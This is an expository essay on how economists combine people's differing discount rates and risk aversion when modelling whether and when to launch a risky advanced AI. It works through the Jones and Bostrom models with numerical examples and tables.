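# Combining different time preferences and risk attitudes in collective decisions about AI risk

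## The collective choice and the concepts it needs

People differ in how much weight they give the future and in how willing they are to take risks. In most of life these differences cause little trouble because people can make their own choices, but a policy on advanced AI applies to everyone. Economists usually approach such a policy by imagining a planner, a decision-maker who ranks policies for a whole society with one objective function. The planner therefore needs one attitude to time and one attitude to risk. How to derive these when people disagree is an old problem in the theory of collective choice, and economic arguments for speeding up or slowing down AI depend on some answer to it.

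Suppose a society can launch a powerful AI now or wait a year. Launching it would bring both very large benefits and a risk of human extinction. The society's engineers expect another year of safety work to cut that risk from 10% to 6%. Ruth would launch now. Tom would wait because he values later years almost as much as this one and does not want to lose them. Mei is no more patient than Ruth, but great wealth appeals to her less, so she sees less reason to gamble for it. Omar is as patient as Ruth and as willing to gamble, but he would wait because he thinks the engineers have underestimated the danger.

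*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) compares the choice of when to develop superintelligence to a heart patient's choice of when to have a dangerous operation. The best date for surgery depends on the patient's tolerance for risk, how heavily the patient discounts later years of life, and whether a more skilful surgeon is likely to become available. Waiting is also risky, because the disease may kill the patient in the meantime. Unlike heart patients, who can each choose their own date, everyone must face the risks of superintelligence at the same time.

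### Patience

Economists describe a person's patience with the discounted-utility model. Utility is a number for how well off the person is in a given year. The model multiplies next year's utility by a discount factor δ, which lies between 0 and 1, multiplies the following year's by δ², and so on, and adds up the results:

U = u(c₀) + δu(c₁) + δ²u(c₂) + …

Here c₀ is consumption this year, c₁ is consumption next year, and the function u converts consumption into utility. A low δ means impatience. Economists often quote a discount rate ρ instead, where δ = 1/(1 + ρ), so a higher rate means a lower δ.

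Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, imagine a household whose two members have discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8, or discount rates of 100% and 25%. If a policy will give each of them 100 units of utility in two years, it is worth 0.5 × 0.5 × 100 = 25 units today to the impatient member and 0.8 × 0.8 × 100 = 64 to the patient one. If the benefit is ten years away instead, the figures are about 0.1 and 10.7. The patient member therefore values the benefit about two and a half times as highly as the impatient member does when it is two years away, and about 110 times as highly when it is ten years away.

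Paul Samuelson introduced the discounted-utility model in a five-page article in 1937, but he did not endorse it as a guide to policy. He called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise a discounted sum of utility, and he disavowed any connection between the model and welfare. Economists still adopted it almost at once, both to describe behaviour and to judge public projects. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002), which recounts this history, attributes the model's adoption largely to its simplicity and its likeness to the compound-interest formula. The model uses a single discount rate to represent several motives that earlier writers had kept apart. In 1834, for example, John Rae discussed the wish to leave something to one's heirs, the capacity for self-restraint, the uncertainty of life and the pull of an immediate pleasure.

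For AI, it helps to separate at least two of these again. Frederick and colleagues use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later outcome, including doubt that it will happen, and "time preference" only for wanting utility sooner rather than later. Bostrom makes a similar distinction, modeling the chance of dying separately and reserving the discount rate for people who simply care less about later outcomes.

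### Willingness to gamble

The usual way to evaluate a risky choice is by its expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If a launch kills everyone with probability p, and extinction has a utility of zero, the launch has an expected utility of (1 − p) times the utility of life after a success. The choice of zero point is arbitrary, but setting extinction at zero means that a life worth living must have a utility above zero.

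How good is life after a success? That depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and economists commonly capture this with a function that has constant relative risk aversion (CRRA). The economist Charles Jones applies it to AI. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, writes it as

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1 − γ) when γ is not 1, and u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1.

The parameter γ is the person's risk aversion. When consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls to a half if γ = 1, to a quarter if γ = 2 and to an eighth if γ = 3. Risk aversion is "constant" in the sense that someone with a given γ treats a gamble on 10% of their consumption the same way whether they are rich or poor. The constant ū sets how good it is to be alive at all. Jones chooses ū so that a year of life for the average American is worth six times a year's consumption, in line with a value of about $250,000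 for a year of life and consumption of about $40,000.

When γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling. With γ = 2, for example, the function is ū − 1/c. If today's consumption is 1, doubling it raises utility by a half, from ū − 1 to ū − ½. All further growth, even to infinite consumption, could add only another half, because 1/c shrinks towards zero but never goes below it. Every γ above 1 gives a ceiling, because the second term of the formula is then negative and shrinks towards zero as consumption grows. With γ = 1 there is no ceiling, and each doubling adds the same amount. Two people with different values of γ can therefore agree that an AI would make them extremely rich and still disagree about whether that is worth a serious chance of death.

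How to interpret a value of γ depends on what the utility function is applied to. Bostrom applies the CRRA form to quality-adjusted years of life and takes a γ of 0.26 from research in health economics. Jones tries much higher values of 1, 2 and 3, but he applies them to consumption, so the two sets of numbers don't estimate the same quantity. Besides risk aversion, the curvature of the utility function also measures how much a person dislikes ups and downs in consumption from year to year. It has only this second meaning in *Aggregation of Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Gollier and Zeckhauser, 2005), which assumes no uncertainty. A person might plausibly hate gambles and not mind an uneven income, or the reverse, but the standard model can't represent this because it uses the same curvature for both attitudes.

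### Three ways to disagree about a launch

To compare the four citizens numerically, suppose that a successful launch permanently multiplies everyone's consumption by fifty, roughly the gap Jones cites between living standards in the United States and in the least developed countries. Suppose also that consumption stays flat until a launch, that nobody faces any other risk of death, and that everyone values a year of life today at Jones's figure. Ruth is the baseline, and each of the others differs from her in one respect.

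| | Discount factor | γ | Believed risk, now / in a year | Value of launching now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.80 | 1 | 10% / 6% | 44.6 | 43.3 |
| Tom | 0.95 | 1 | 10% / 6% | 178.4 | 183.0 |
| Mei | 0.80 | 2 | 10% / 6% | 31.4 | 32.2 |
| Omar | 0.80 | 1 | 20% / 10% | 39.6 | 41.7 |

Ruth's first figure, for launching now, is a 90% chance of a yearly utility of 9.9, summed over all future years with her discount factor. Her second, for waiting, is one more year at today's utility of 6, followed by a 94% chance of the same 9.9 a year, starting a year later. Only Ruth has a higher figure for launching now than for waiting. The figures are invented and the margins are narrow, and with other numbers greater patience could favour an earlier launch. Still, the table shows that a difference in impatience, risk aversion or belief alone can reverse the choice.

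Tom, Mei and Omar vote the same way for different reasons, which the votes alone don't show. Evidence about the AI could bring Omar round to Ruth's view, or Ruth to his. But Tom accepts every fact that Ruth accepts, so no test of the AI would settle their disagreement.

In practice, it is easy to confuse impatience with a belief that humanity may die out. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) study people who have no time preference but know that humanity may die out. If the chance of extinction is M in each year, such a person multiplies the utility of year t by (1 − M)^t, the probability that humanity will still exist. That is the discounted-utility formula with 1 − M in place of δ. A person with no time preference who expected a 20% chance of extinction every year would therefore weigh the future exactly as Ruth does. Anyone who infers a discount rate from people's behaviour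 and then subtracts the danger from AI separately may be counting that danger twice, because the discount rate may already include it.

Circumstances also matter, even among people with identical tastes and beliefs. Jones notes that people with low consumption have more to gain from growth and would accept larger gambles with their lives than the rich would. Bostrom adds that the old and the sick may not live to see a postponed launch.

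### The planner and the demands on its ranking

A planner has to turn these people into one ranking of policies. The simplest method is to add up their utilities, after multiplying each person's by a number called a welfare weight:

V = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Much of the work on AI adds up people's utilities without having to choose how to weight them. Jones gives every member of the population the same utility function and discount rate, so his planner's total is one person's utility times the number of people. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence. Its benevolent planner maximises their joint payoff and counts ruin twice, because both players suffer it.

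When people's preferences differ, the weight given to each person can determine the collective choice. Suppose a planner is choosing for Ruth and Tom alone, and launching now is better for Ruth by 1.3 units and worse for Tom by 4.6. A planner who adds their totals will wait. But Tom's totals are large partly because he discounts less, which makes future wellbeing add more to them. Jackson and Yariv mention a common correction, which is to multiply each person's total by 1 − δ so that a steady level of wellbeing counts equally for the patient and the impatient. Ruth's gain then becomes 0.27 and Tom's loss 0.23, and the planner launches even though neither person's preferences have changed. Choosing between the two scales is an ethical judgement about how much a patient person's stake should count, and a planner can easily make it without noticing.

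Economists therefore look for conditions that a collective ranking should meet whatever the weights. The most widely accepted is the Pareto principle, or unanimity, under which the collective ranking must place one policy above another if everyone prefers it. Pakhnin's (2021) survey of this literature, *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, treats this as a minimal reasonable requirement. Ranking policies by a sum of utilities with positive weights always satisfies it. In a society of Tom, Mei and Omar, the principle requires the planner to wait, but if Ruth joins them, they no longer all agree and it doesn't require either choice.

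A second demand is that the ranking should not be dictatorial, meaning that it should not follow one person's preferences and ignore everyone else's. The word is weaker here than in politics because, as Pakhnin points out, Jackson and Yariv call a ranking dictatorial whenever it coincides with some member's own preferences, even if nobody chose that member in advance. A rule of always following the citizen with the median discount factor is dictatorial in their sense, although the median citizen may be a different person in every society. Someone who thinks that rule is fair will be less troubled by a ranking being called dictatorial.

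The third demand is time consistency. *Collective Intertemporal Choice* (Millner and Heal, 2015) distinguishes it from the related idea of time invariance and defines it as the requirement that a plan that is best at one date still be best at every later date. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of a person who means to save for retirement but, each time a contribution falls due, prefers to spend the money on one more small indulgence. Pakhnin gives a public example, in which a planner begins an expensive project this year and cancels it halfway through the next. A government would be inconsistent in the same way if it promised a two-year pause before a launch and abandoned the pause after one year, having learned nothing new. It would not be inconsistent if it ended the pause early because safety tests went unexpectedly well, since a sensible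 plan can include a response to good news.

A single person with a constant discount factor meets this demand automatically. Today, year six counts δ times as much as year five, and it still does when year five arrives. Jackson and Yariv's impossibility theorem concerns whether a planner for several such people can also meet the demand while respecting unanimity and avoiding dictatorship.

### What people can trade and what they must share

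These differences would matter little if each person could have the policy they preferred, and for many goods they nearly can. Pakhnin contrasts two villages. In the first, the villagers can divide a meadow into plots, and each can decide how heavily to graze their own plot based on how patient they are. The second village has a fishing ground. Fish swim across any boundary, so the villagers have to agree on one total catch. They can issue tradable quotas, but trading won't determine how many to issue.

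The meadow is a case of private consumption, where trade can accommodate differences in patience. The same is true in the household with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8 if both members start with equal, steady incomes. For a small loan, the impatient member will repay up to 2 units next year for each unit borrowed now, and the patient one will lend for any repayment over 1.25. At a repayment of 1.6, both are better off without having to agree on a discount rate. Gollier and Zeckhauser describe the same exchange across a whole economy, where less patient people consume more early on and less later, while more patient people do the opposite.

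Human survival is common consumption, an outcome that everyone shares and nobody can opt out of. Tom cannot choose a 6% risk for himself while Ruth takes 10%. Growiec and Prettner point out that this makes extinction unusual even among ways of dying. A person who cares about descendants can partly insure against their own death by having children, since the family line goes on, but there is no such insurance against the death of everyone. Borrowing does not help much either, because nobody would repay a loan that falls due after extinction.

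An AI launch involves both kinds of good. Much of the extra income would be private, and governments could tax it, share it out or use it to compensate people who had wanted a different date. Tom might pay Ruth to put up with a year's delay. Such payments could reduce the disagreement, but Tom and Ruth would still share one launch date and one level of risk. The problem can arise even when some benefits are private, because Jackson and Yariv require only that each person can judge how well they would fare under each collective decision.

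Researchers disagree about whether any single objective can stand for people who differ. Most economic models of AI keep a single planner and leave the differences between people for later work. Bostrom mostly analyzes the world's present population as a whole, then acknowledges that the best date is not the same for everyone in it. The economist Alan Kirman, whom Pakhnin quotes, criticized economics in general for replacing a varied population with one representative person, which he considered unjustified and usually misleading. Some theorists would keep the planner but let the welfare weights change over time, count the preferences of future generations, or limit the force of unanimity. Others would drop the planner and let people vote or bargain.

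## One planner deciding whether the risk is worth taking

Jones asks when a society should keep using a technology that could make it very rich or wipe it out. The figures below come from the 2023 working paper, which appeared in a journal the following year as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024). Everyone alive in the model has the same tastes and income, so the planner faces no disagreement. Even so, the planner's choices range from never starting the AI to accepting a 99% chance of extinction, depending on a few parameters.

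### Running the AI until life becomes too valuable

In the simpler of two models, society can run an advanced AI for T years and then switch it off for good. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption at a rate g and brings a risk h of extinction. (Jones writes this risk as δ, the letter that already stands for the discount factor.) By the end, consumption has grown from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the probability that humanity has survived is e^(−hT). To keep the problem simple, all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, as soon as the planner picks T, and the survivors then consume the same amount every year forever. With a population N and a discount rate ρ, expected welfare is

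EU = (N/ρ) × e^(−hT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

One more year of AI adds g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the utility of one extra unit of consumption. It also destroys h × u(c) in expectation, since extinction would cost people everything they now enjoy. The planner should stop when the gain no longer exceeds the loss, which happens when

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = g/h

The left-hand side, v(c), is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, which is about 6 for the average American today. Suppose that AI brings growth of 10% a year and a yearly extinction risk of 1%. Another year of use is then worth 10% of consumption, and the expected loss from extinction is 1% times 6, or 6% of consumption, so the planner starts the AI. But v(c) rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. Once v(c) reaches 10, the expected loss equals the gain and the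 planner switches the AI off.

How long that takes depends on γ. With log utility (γ = 1), v(c) rises by one each time consumption grows by a factor of about 2.7, so consumption must grow by a factor of about 55 for v(c) to rise from 6 to 10. With γ = 2, and c measured as a multiple of today's consumption, v(c) equals 7c − 1 and reaches 10 once consumption has grown by 57%.

| γ | Consumption at shutdown (today = 1) | Years of use | Total risk of extinction |
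|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.6 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

If the risk is 2% a year, the expected loss in the first year of use is 12% of consumption. That is more than the 10% gain, so the planner never starts the AI at any of these values of γ. The break-even risk is 1.67% a year. A planner with log utility would therefore accept a one-in-three chance of ending humanity if the yearly risk were 1%, but would not use the AI if it were 2%. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up" and uses them only as illustrations.

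When γ is below 1, v(c) can fall as people get richer. With γ = 0.5, it falls from 6 towards 2, so if the AI is worth starting, the planner never has reason to stop it. Expected utility keeps growing while the probability that anyone survives shrinks to zero.

Patience makes no difference in this model, because ρ multiplies both the gain and the loss and cancels out. Tom and Ruth, who differ only in patience, would run the AI for the same length of time. This result follows from the assumption that everything happens at once, which the second model partly relaxes.

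### The highest risk worth accepting

In the second model the planner decides once, either to launch or to do without AI permanently. A launch kills everyone immediately with probability p. If it doesn't, consumption grows faster from then on. The planner launches if (1 − p) × U(AI) is greater than U(no AI), so the risk cutoff is

p* = 1 − U(no AI)/U(AI)

Jones calculates each U by adding up the discounted utility of everyone alive at each date. For γ above 1, with today's consumption set at 1, welfare per person now alive comes to

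U = ū/r − 1/[(γ − 1)(r + (γ − 1)g)]

where r is the discount rate minus the birth rate plus the death rate. Births lower r because they mean that more people will be alive to enjoy later years, and deaths raise it. In the main case, r is 2%, of which 1% is the death rate, and consumption would grow by 2% a year without AI.

With γ = 2, ū is 7. The first term is then 7/0.02 = 350, the welfare if everyone lived at the ceiling of utility from the start. The second term subtracts the shortfall below that ceiling, which is 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25 without AI and 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 8.3 with AI growth of 10%. Welfare is therefore 325 without AI and 341.7 with it, and the cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. Even a "singularity", by which Jones means consumption becoming infinite at once, would remove only the last 8.3 units of shortfall and raise the cutoff to 7.1%.

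The full set of cutoffs is as follows:

| γ | 10% growth | Singularity | 10% growth, death rate halved | Singularity, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

The last two columns cover the case where AI also cures enough disease to halve the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. For γ = 2 and γ = 3, this matters far more than any amount of extra consumption, because utility from consumption has a ceiling, while each additional year of life is worth as much as the one before. The planner is now risking years of life to gain more of them, so sharply diminishing returns to money are no longer a reason for caution. Disagreement about γ also matters less when lives are longer. The cutoff for γ = 2 is more than twice the cutoff for γ = 3 if life expectancy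 stays at 100 years, but the two are less than four percentage points apart if it doubles.

When γ is 1 or less, the cutoff for a singularity is 100%, so the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that a large literature in economics concentrates on values of γ above 1. Many people would share his reaction, but it is a judgement about which answers are acceptable and doesn't show that people actually have a γ above 1.

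### Which way patience pushes

Jones finds that greater patience can make a planner accept either less or more risk from AI, depending on how AI affects the death rate. Lowering the discount rate net of births from 1% to −0.45% gives much more weight to later generations. For a singularity and γ = 2, this change lowers the cutoff for acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI leaves the death rate unchanged, but raises it from 30.4% to 91.2% if AI halves the death rate.

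If AI doesn't lower the death rate, most of the benefit of a launch comes early, because ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the ceiling anyway. Extinction would take away the later years too, so the more those years count, the worse the gamble looks. The cutoff approaches zero as r does. A lower death rate has the opposite effect because its benefits build up. The gap between the population with AI and the population without it grows every year, and a planner who hardly discounts the future counts all of those extra people. In this example r is 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with it, which makes the future with AI worth about eleven times as much.

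Much of the 91% cutoff therefore comes from counting people who would never be born without AI. Someone who considered only their own life, and had no time preference, would have a cutoff of about 52% for the same singularity, which is still very high but reflects a different moral position. Jones also describes a world with a fixed number of births, where doubling everyone's lifespan doubles the population. In that world, an undiscounted sum of utilities justifies a risk of up to 50%.

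The effect of patience also depends on γ. With log utility there is no ceiling, so each further year of rapid growth adds as much utility as the last, and the largest benefits lie in the distant future. The cutoff without mortality gains becomes

p* = (g_AI − g₀)/(g_AI + ūr)

where g_AI and g₀ are the growth rates with and without AI, and it rises as r falls. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate cutoffs for a similar one-off gamble and find both patterns. When AI growth is 30% and utility is logarithmic, lowering the discount rate from 5% to 0.2% raises the cutoff from 34% to 88%. When γ is 1.5, the same change lowers it from 0.28% to 0.08%.

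We therefore can't tell whether Tom or Ruth would take the bigger risk just from knowing that Tom is more patient. Both have log utility, so if AI promised lasting rapid growth and the only alternative were never to launch, Tom would accept a higher risk than Ruth. But when they could wait a year for a safer launch, Tom preferred to wait and Ruth did not.

### Making the AI safer first

Jones's planner takes the danger as given, but in practice a society could spend time or money on reducing it. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds this possibility to the first model, spreads the danger over time, and lets the economy grow by 2% a year while the AI is off. Growth without AI weakens the case for using it. With nearly logarithmic utility, AI growth of 10% and a 1% yearly risk, the best period of use falls from 37 years to 15.

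Houlden then considers a six-month pause before an AI that would bring 30% growth and a 1% yearly risk. The pause reduces that risk to either 0.95% or 0.9%. In the best case it raises the discounted value of the future by 3.27%, but in other cases the delay causes a loss of around 0.4%. The pause helps only when γ is low and either the discount rate is also low or the pause cuts the risk to 0.9%.

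Houlden originally found that planners with a high γ should not pause at all when they could choose the length of the pause and risk fell by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code, which had settled on local optima instead of the best pause overall. The corrected code finds worthwhile pauses that the original had missed. The correction matters because the first results suggested that the people most averse to risk had the least reason to wait. In a calculation with γ = 2, a 2% discount rate and risk that falls by 10% a year, a ten-year pause raises expected welfare by almost 1% compared with launching at once. All of these results assume that someone invests in safety during the pause, since Houlden points out that it does little otherwise.

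Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI will arrive regardless and asks what share of income people should give up to make it less dangerous. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up economic activity worth about 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of roughly 0.3%. Jones also uses the value US regulators place on a life, about $10 million. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head.

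In the model, the best ratio of safety spending to consumption is the product of three numbers: the percentage fall in risk when spending rises by 1%, the size of the risk, and the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. Cautious guesses for these are 0.01, 1% and 180, which give a ratio of 1.8%.

The full calculation supports much higher spending. In its baseline, the risk of extinction in ten years' time is 1%, and half of that risk is avoidable. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. If future generations are given no value, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises the best spending level to 29.5% of GDP. But if the initial risk is 0.1%, or if the money is five times less effective, the best policy is to spend nothing.

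Since nobody knows the true values, Jones repeats the calculation ten million times with different ones, such as an initial risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averages 8.1% of GDP. Spending at least 1% is justified in 65% of the runs, and spending nothing is best in 33%. The runs vary the assumptions about AI, safety research and the value of life, but they keep γ at 2 and the discount factor at 0.99 a year. They therefore do not test what happens when people differ in their attitudes to risk and time.

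Changing γ matters little. If the value of remaining life stays the same, the baseline spending of 15.8% becomes about 18% with γ = 1 and 14% with γ = 3. Impatience matters more. Anyone with a yearly discount factor below about 0.86, including Ruth at 0.80, would spend nothing in the baseline case because the danger is ten years away. Still, the case for substantial safety spending holds for a much wider range of people than the case for any particular answer about whether to launch.

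A different approach is to set limits on danger and delay without weighing one against the other. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models a regulator who caps both the monthly risk of a catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and how many months development may fall behind its normal schedule. In the paper's scenario, the risk is 75% if development goes at full speed, based on judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under one policy, the company first devotes all its computing power to safety research. It then follows the normal path of development, and because its computing power has grown in the meantime, it has some left for more safety work. This reduces the risk to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. Both figures use the least favourable assumption about safety research under which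 the policy can stay within both caps.

The regulator can apply the two caps without a γ or discount rate, but needs some view of risk and delay to set them. If loss of control meant extinction, Jones's planner with γ = 2 would still reject the remaining 8% risk when AI brings only 10% growth, but would easily accept it when AI also halves the death rate.

### Whose numbers go in

The cutoffs in the second model do not depend on any estimate of the actual risk, but the planner needs one to decide. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. The 5% estimate is almost exactly the cutoff for γ = 2 when AI does not lengthen lives, so a small change in either number would reverse the decision. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that this line of work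 takes for granted that a misaligned superintelligence would harm people.

The utility of death is set at zero by convention, but the results depend on the gap in utility between life and death, which comes from the claim that a year of life is worth six years' consumption. If it were worth twelve, the planner in the first model would never start an AI with a 1% yearly risk, and the cutoff for γ = 2 in the second model would fall from 4.9% to 2.6%. If it were worth three, the planner in the first model would run even an AI with a 2% yearly risk for a while, and the cutoff in the second would rise to 8.7%. The gap includes only what people would lose themselves, not any further loss from the end of humanity as such.

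This may explain most of the difference between Jones's cutoffs and the much lower ones in Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)*. With γ = 1.5, a 3% discount rate and AI growth of 30%, they conclude that a planner should accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. (One sentence in their paper misprints this as 0.0028%.) They set utility to zero at a subsistence level of consumption, and their results for log utility imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. At γ = 1.5, people that far above subsistence already have 99.5% of the greatest utility possible, and a year of life is worth about 430 years' consumption. Replacing 430 with Jones's figure of six, and changing nothing else, raises the cutoff to about 16%. Growiec and Prettner vary γ, the discount rate and the growth rate widely, but they keep the ratio of today's consumption to subsistence fixed,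 so they do not test how much the cutoff depends on it.

In practice, no single planner controls AI development. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that when the market is large enough, competing firms will race to build artificial general intelligence even though each expects to lose by achieving it. A cutoff may help a government decide what to aim for, but it doesn't predict what companies will do.

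The planner also has a single γ and a single level of income, and Jones remarks that people who differ in either would feel very differently about using AI. In the first model, with γ = 2, a yearly risk of 1%, and AI growth that raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year, a person with average consumption wants to run the AI for 4.5 years. Someone who consumes half as much values a year of life at two and a half years of their own spending, and wants to run the AI for more than eleven years, at a total risk of about 11%. Someone who consumes twice the average values a year of life at thirteen years of their own spending, and would never start the AI. A planner who uses the average income picks 4.5 years, which neither of the other two would choose.

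Someone who consumes twice the average values a year of life at thirteen years of their own spending and would never start the AI. A planner who uses the average income picks 4.5 years, which suits neither of the other two.

Choosing a single value of γ already favours some people over others, even before the separate problem of how to combine different values. Growiec and Prettner prefer a γ above 1 because most estimates of individuals' risk aversion are in that range. They add that the decision may fall to a few political leaders or heads of AI companies, who seem unusually willing to gamble, and that a γ of 1 or less partly allows for this. In their model, with a 3% discount rate and AI growth of 30%, lowering γ from 1.5 to 1 raises the highest extinction risk the planner would accept from 0.28% to 45%. If the risk were 10%, a planner with a γ of 1.5 would refuse to launch and one with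 a γ of 1 would go ahead, even if they agreed on every fact about the AI.

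## One planner deciding when to launch

Bostrom asks when to accept the risk from AI, since it may shrink while people wait, whereas Jones's planner decides only whether to accept a given risk. Bostrom compares developing AI to a heart operation, where refusing is also dangerous, because about 170,000 people die every day and most people now alive will be dead within decades if nothing changes. Critics of AI development often compare it instead to Russian roulette, where anyone who declines to pull the trigger stays safe.

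This argument uses a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal view also counts everyone who might be born later. Bostrom leaves the impersonal view for future work, and much of the dispute about the paper is about that choice.

### Forty years against 1,400

In the simplest version of the problem, the planner chooses between launching now and never launching. Bostrom assumes that the average person has about 40 years left to live, since global life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. After a successful launch, medicine would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. Such a person has about a 0.07% chance of dying each year, and at that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. A launch that kills everyone with probability p therefore raises life expectancy if (1 − p) × 1,400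 is more than 40, which holds for any p below 97%.

The cutoff is lower if AI achieves less. If it added only 20 years to the average life, the cutoff would be 33%, or 67% if it also made each year twice as good.

When readers mistook 97% for a risk that Bostrom considered acceptable, Bostrom replied that the calculation only shows when life expectancy rises, and that it ignores differences between people and the possibility that extra years lose value as they accumulate. Few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die at once, although the toss would not change their life expectancy.

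Bostrom's later models allow for this by setting γ to 0.26 for years of life. If we treat 40 and 1,400 years as fixed lengths of life, this γ lowers the cutoff only to 93%. A γ of 0.9 would lower it to 30%, and with a γ of 1 or more, immediate death becomes infinitely bad and no risk of it is acceptable. The health-economics estimates that Bostrom relies on imply values between 0.15 and 0.35. Those estimates come from choices about ordinary lifespans, so applying them to a life of 1,400 years is a long extrapolation.

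### When another year stops being worth the wait

Suppose safety research reduces the risk p at a steady rate k. Before a launch, people die at a yearly rate m₀ and each year of life has quality q₀. After a successful launch, the death rate is m₁ and the quality is q₁. With a discount rate of ρ, life after a success is worth V = q₁/(m₁ + ρ).

Waiting a little longer has two benefits. It reduces the risk, which is worth k × p × V a year, and people enjoy their present lives in the meantime, which is worth q₀ a year. The cost is that some people will die before the launch, and that the others will get its benefits later. Together these lose a fraction m₀ + ρ of the launch's expected value, (1 − p)V, each year. The planner should launch when the benefits no longer exceed the cost:

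kpV + q₀ = (m₀ + ρ)(1 − p)V

Solving for p gives the risk at which to launch:

p* = [(m₀ + ρ) − (q₀/q₁)(m₁ + ρ)] / (k + m₀ + ρ)

If the risk starts at p₀ and p₀ is above p*, the planner waits ln(p₀/p*)/k years. Otherwise the planner launches at once.

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls at 10% a year, with m₀ = 1/40, m₁ = 1/1,400, no discounting and no change in the quality of life. At first, waiting another year cuts the risk by about five percentage points, which adds 70 years of life expectancy, on top of the year itself. But each person has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year and missing a launch that would give them 700 expected years, an expected loss of 17.5 years. The planner therefore waits 9.5 years, until the risk has fallen to 19.4% and the expected gain and loss from waiting another year are both about 28 years, and then launches.

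The wait is longest when safety research makes moderate progress. If the risk starts at 50% and halves every year, the planner launches after 3.9 years because most of the danger is gone by then. If that same risk falls by only 1% a year, the planner launches immediately because deaths during the wait would outweigh the gain in safety. Bostrom finds that long delays make sense only when the initial risk is very high and progress is slow but still useful. For example, with a starting risk of 80% and progress of 1% a year, the best delay is about 14 years.

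### Impatience can favour either date

The next table keeps the 50% starting risk and the 10% rate of progress, and varies the discount rate. The last two columns set the planner's discount factor to Tom's 0.95 and Ruth's 0.80. Each entry shows the best delay, with the risk at launch in brackets.

| Quality of life after launch | No discounting | 3% discount rate | Tom's patience | Ruth's patience |
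|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 9.5 years (19%) | 11.6 years (16%) | 12.9 years (14%) | 19.7 years (7%) |
| Doubled | 9.3 years (20%) | 6.7 years (26%) | 5.6 years (29%) | 2.5 years (39%) |

Ruth launches almost seven years later than Tom if AI only makes lives longer, but about three years earlier if it also doubles the quality of life.

The formula for p* matches one that Bostrom derives in an appendix to the paper, except that in his model the risk falls by exactly 10% each year, which makes k about 10.5%. With that value, the delays in the first two columns become 9.4 and 11.3 years if quality is unchanged, and 9.2 and 6.7 years if it doubles.

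Impatience has opposite effects in the two rows because the benefits arrive at different times. The main benefit of a longer life comes decades or centuries after the launch, when Ruth hardly cares about it, while extinction would take away the years she values most. But a better life begins on the day of the launch, so an impatient person doesn't want to wait for it. Someone who cared only about the present moment would launch as soon as (1 − p)q₁ exceeded q₀, which happens when the risk p falls below 1 − q₀/q₁. That threshold is 50% if quality doubles and zero if it doesn't change. As the discount rate rises, p* moves steadily from its undiscounted value towards this threshold.

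It follows that greater impatience brings the launch forward if

q₁/q₀ > 1 + (m₀ − m₁)/k

and delays it if the inequality runs the other way, provided that the planner has some reason to wait in the first place. With safety progress of 10% a year, life after the launch has to be at least 24% better than life today. With progress of 1% a year, it has to be about 3.4 times as good.

Bostrom notes that the effect of discounting can change direction, but later remarks that, other things equal, people with higher discount rates should prefer earlier launches. That is true only if the improvement in quality of life passes this threshold. The required improvement is modest when safety research is going well, so the remark may often hold, but we can't tell from a person's impatience alone whether they should prefer an earlier launch.

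Beyond a certain point, a better future makes little difference to the launch date. With a 3% discount rate, even an infinitely good life after the launch would raise p* only to 35%, and the planner would still wait 3.4 years. When the future is that good, only the chance of reaching it matters, and a short wait improves that chance. Jones's planner could reach a cutoff of 100% because the only alternative to launching was to give up that future forever.

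Risk aversion always lengthens the wait in these examples, though not by much. With doubled quality and a 3% discount rate, a γ of 0.26 delays the launch from 6.7 years to about 8.5 and reduces the risk at launch from 26% to 21%.

### A short pause at the end

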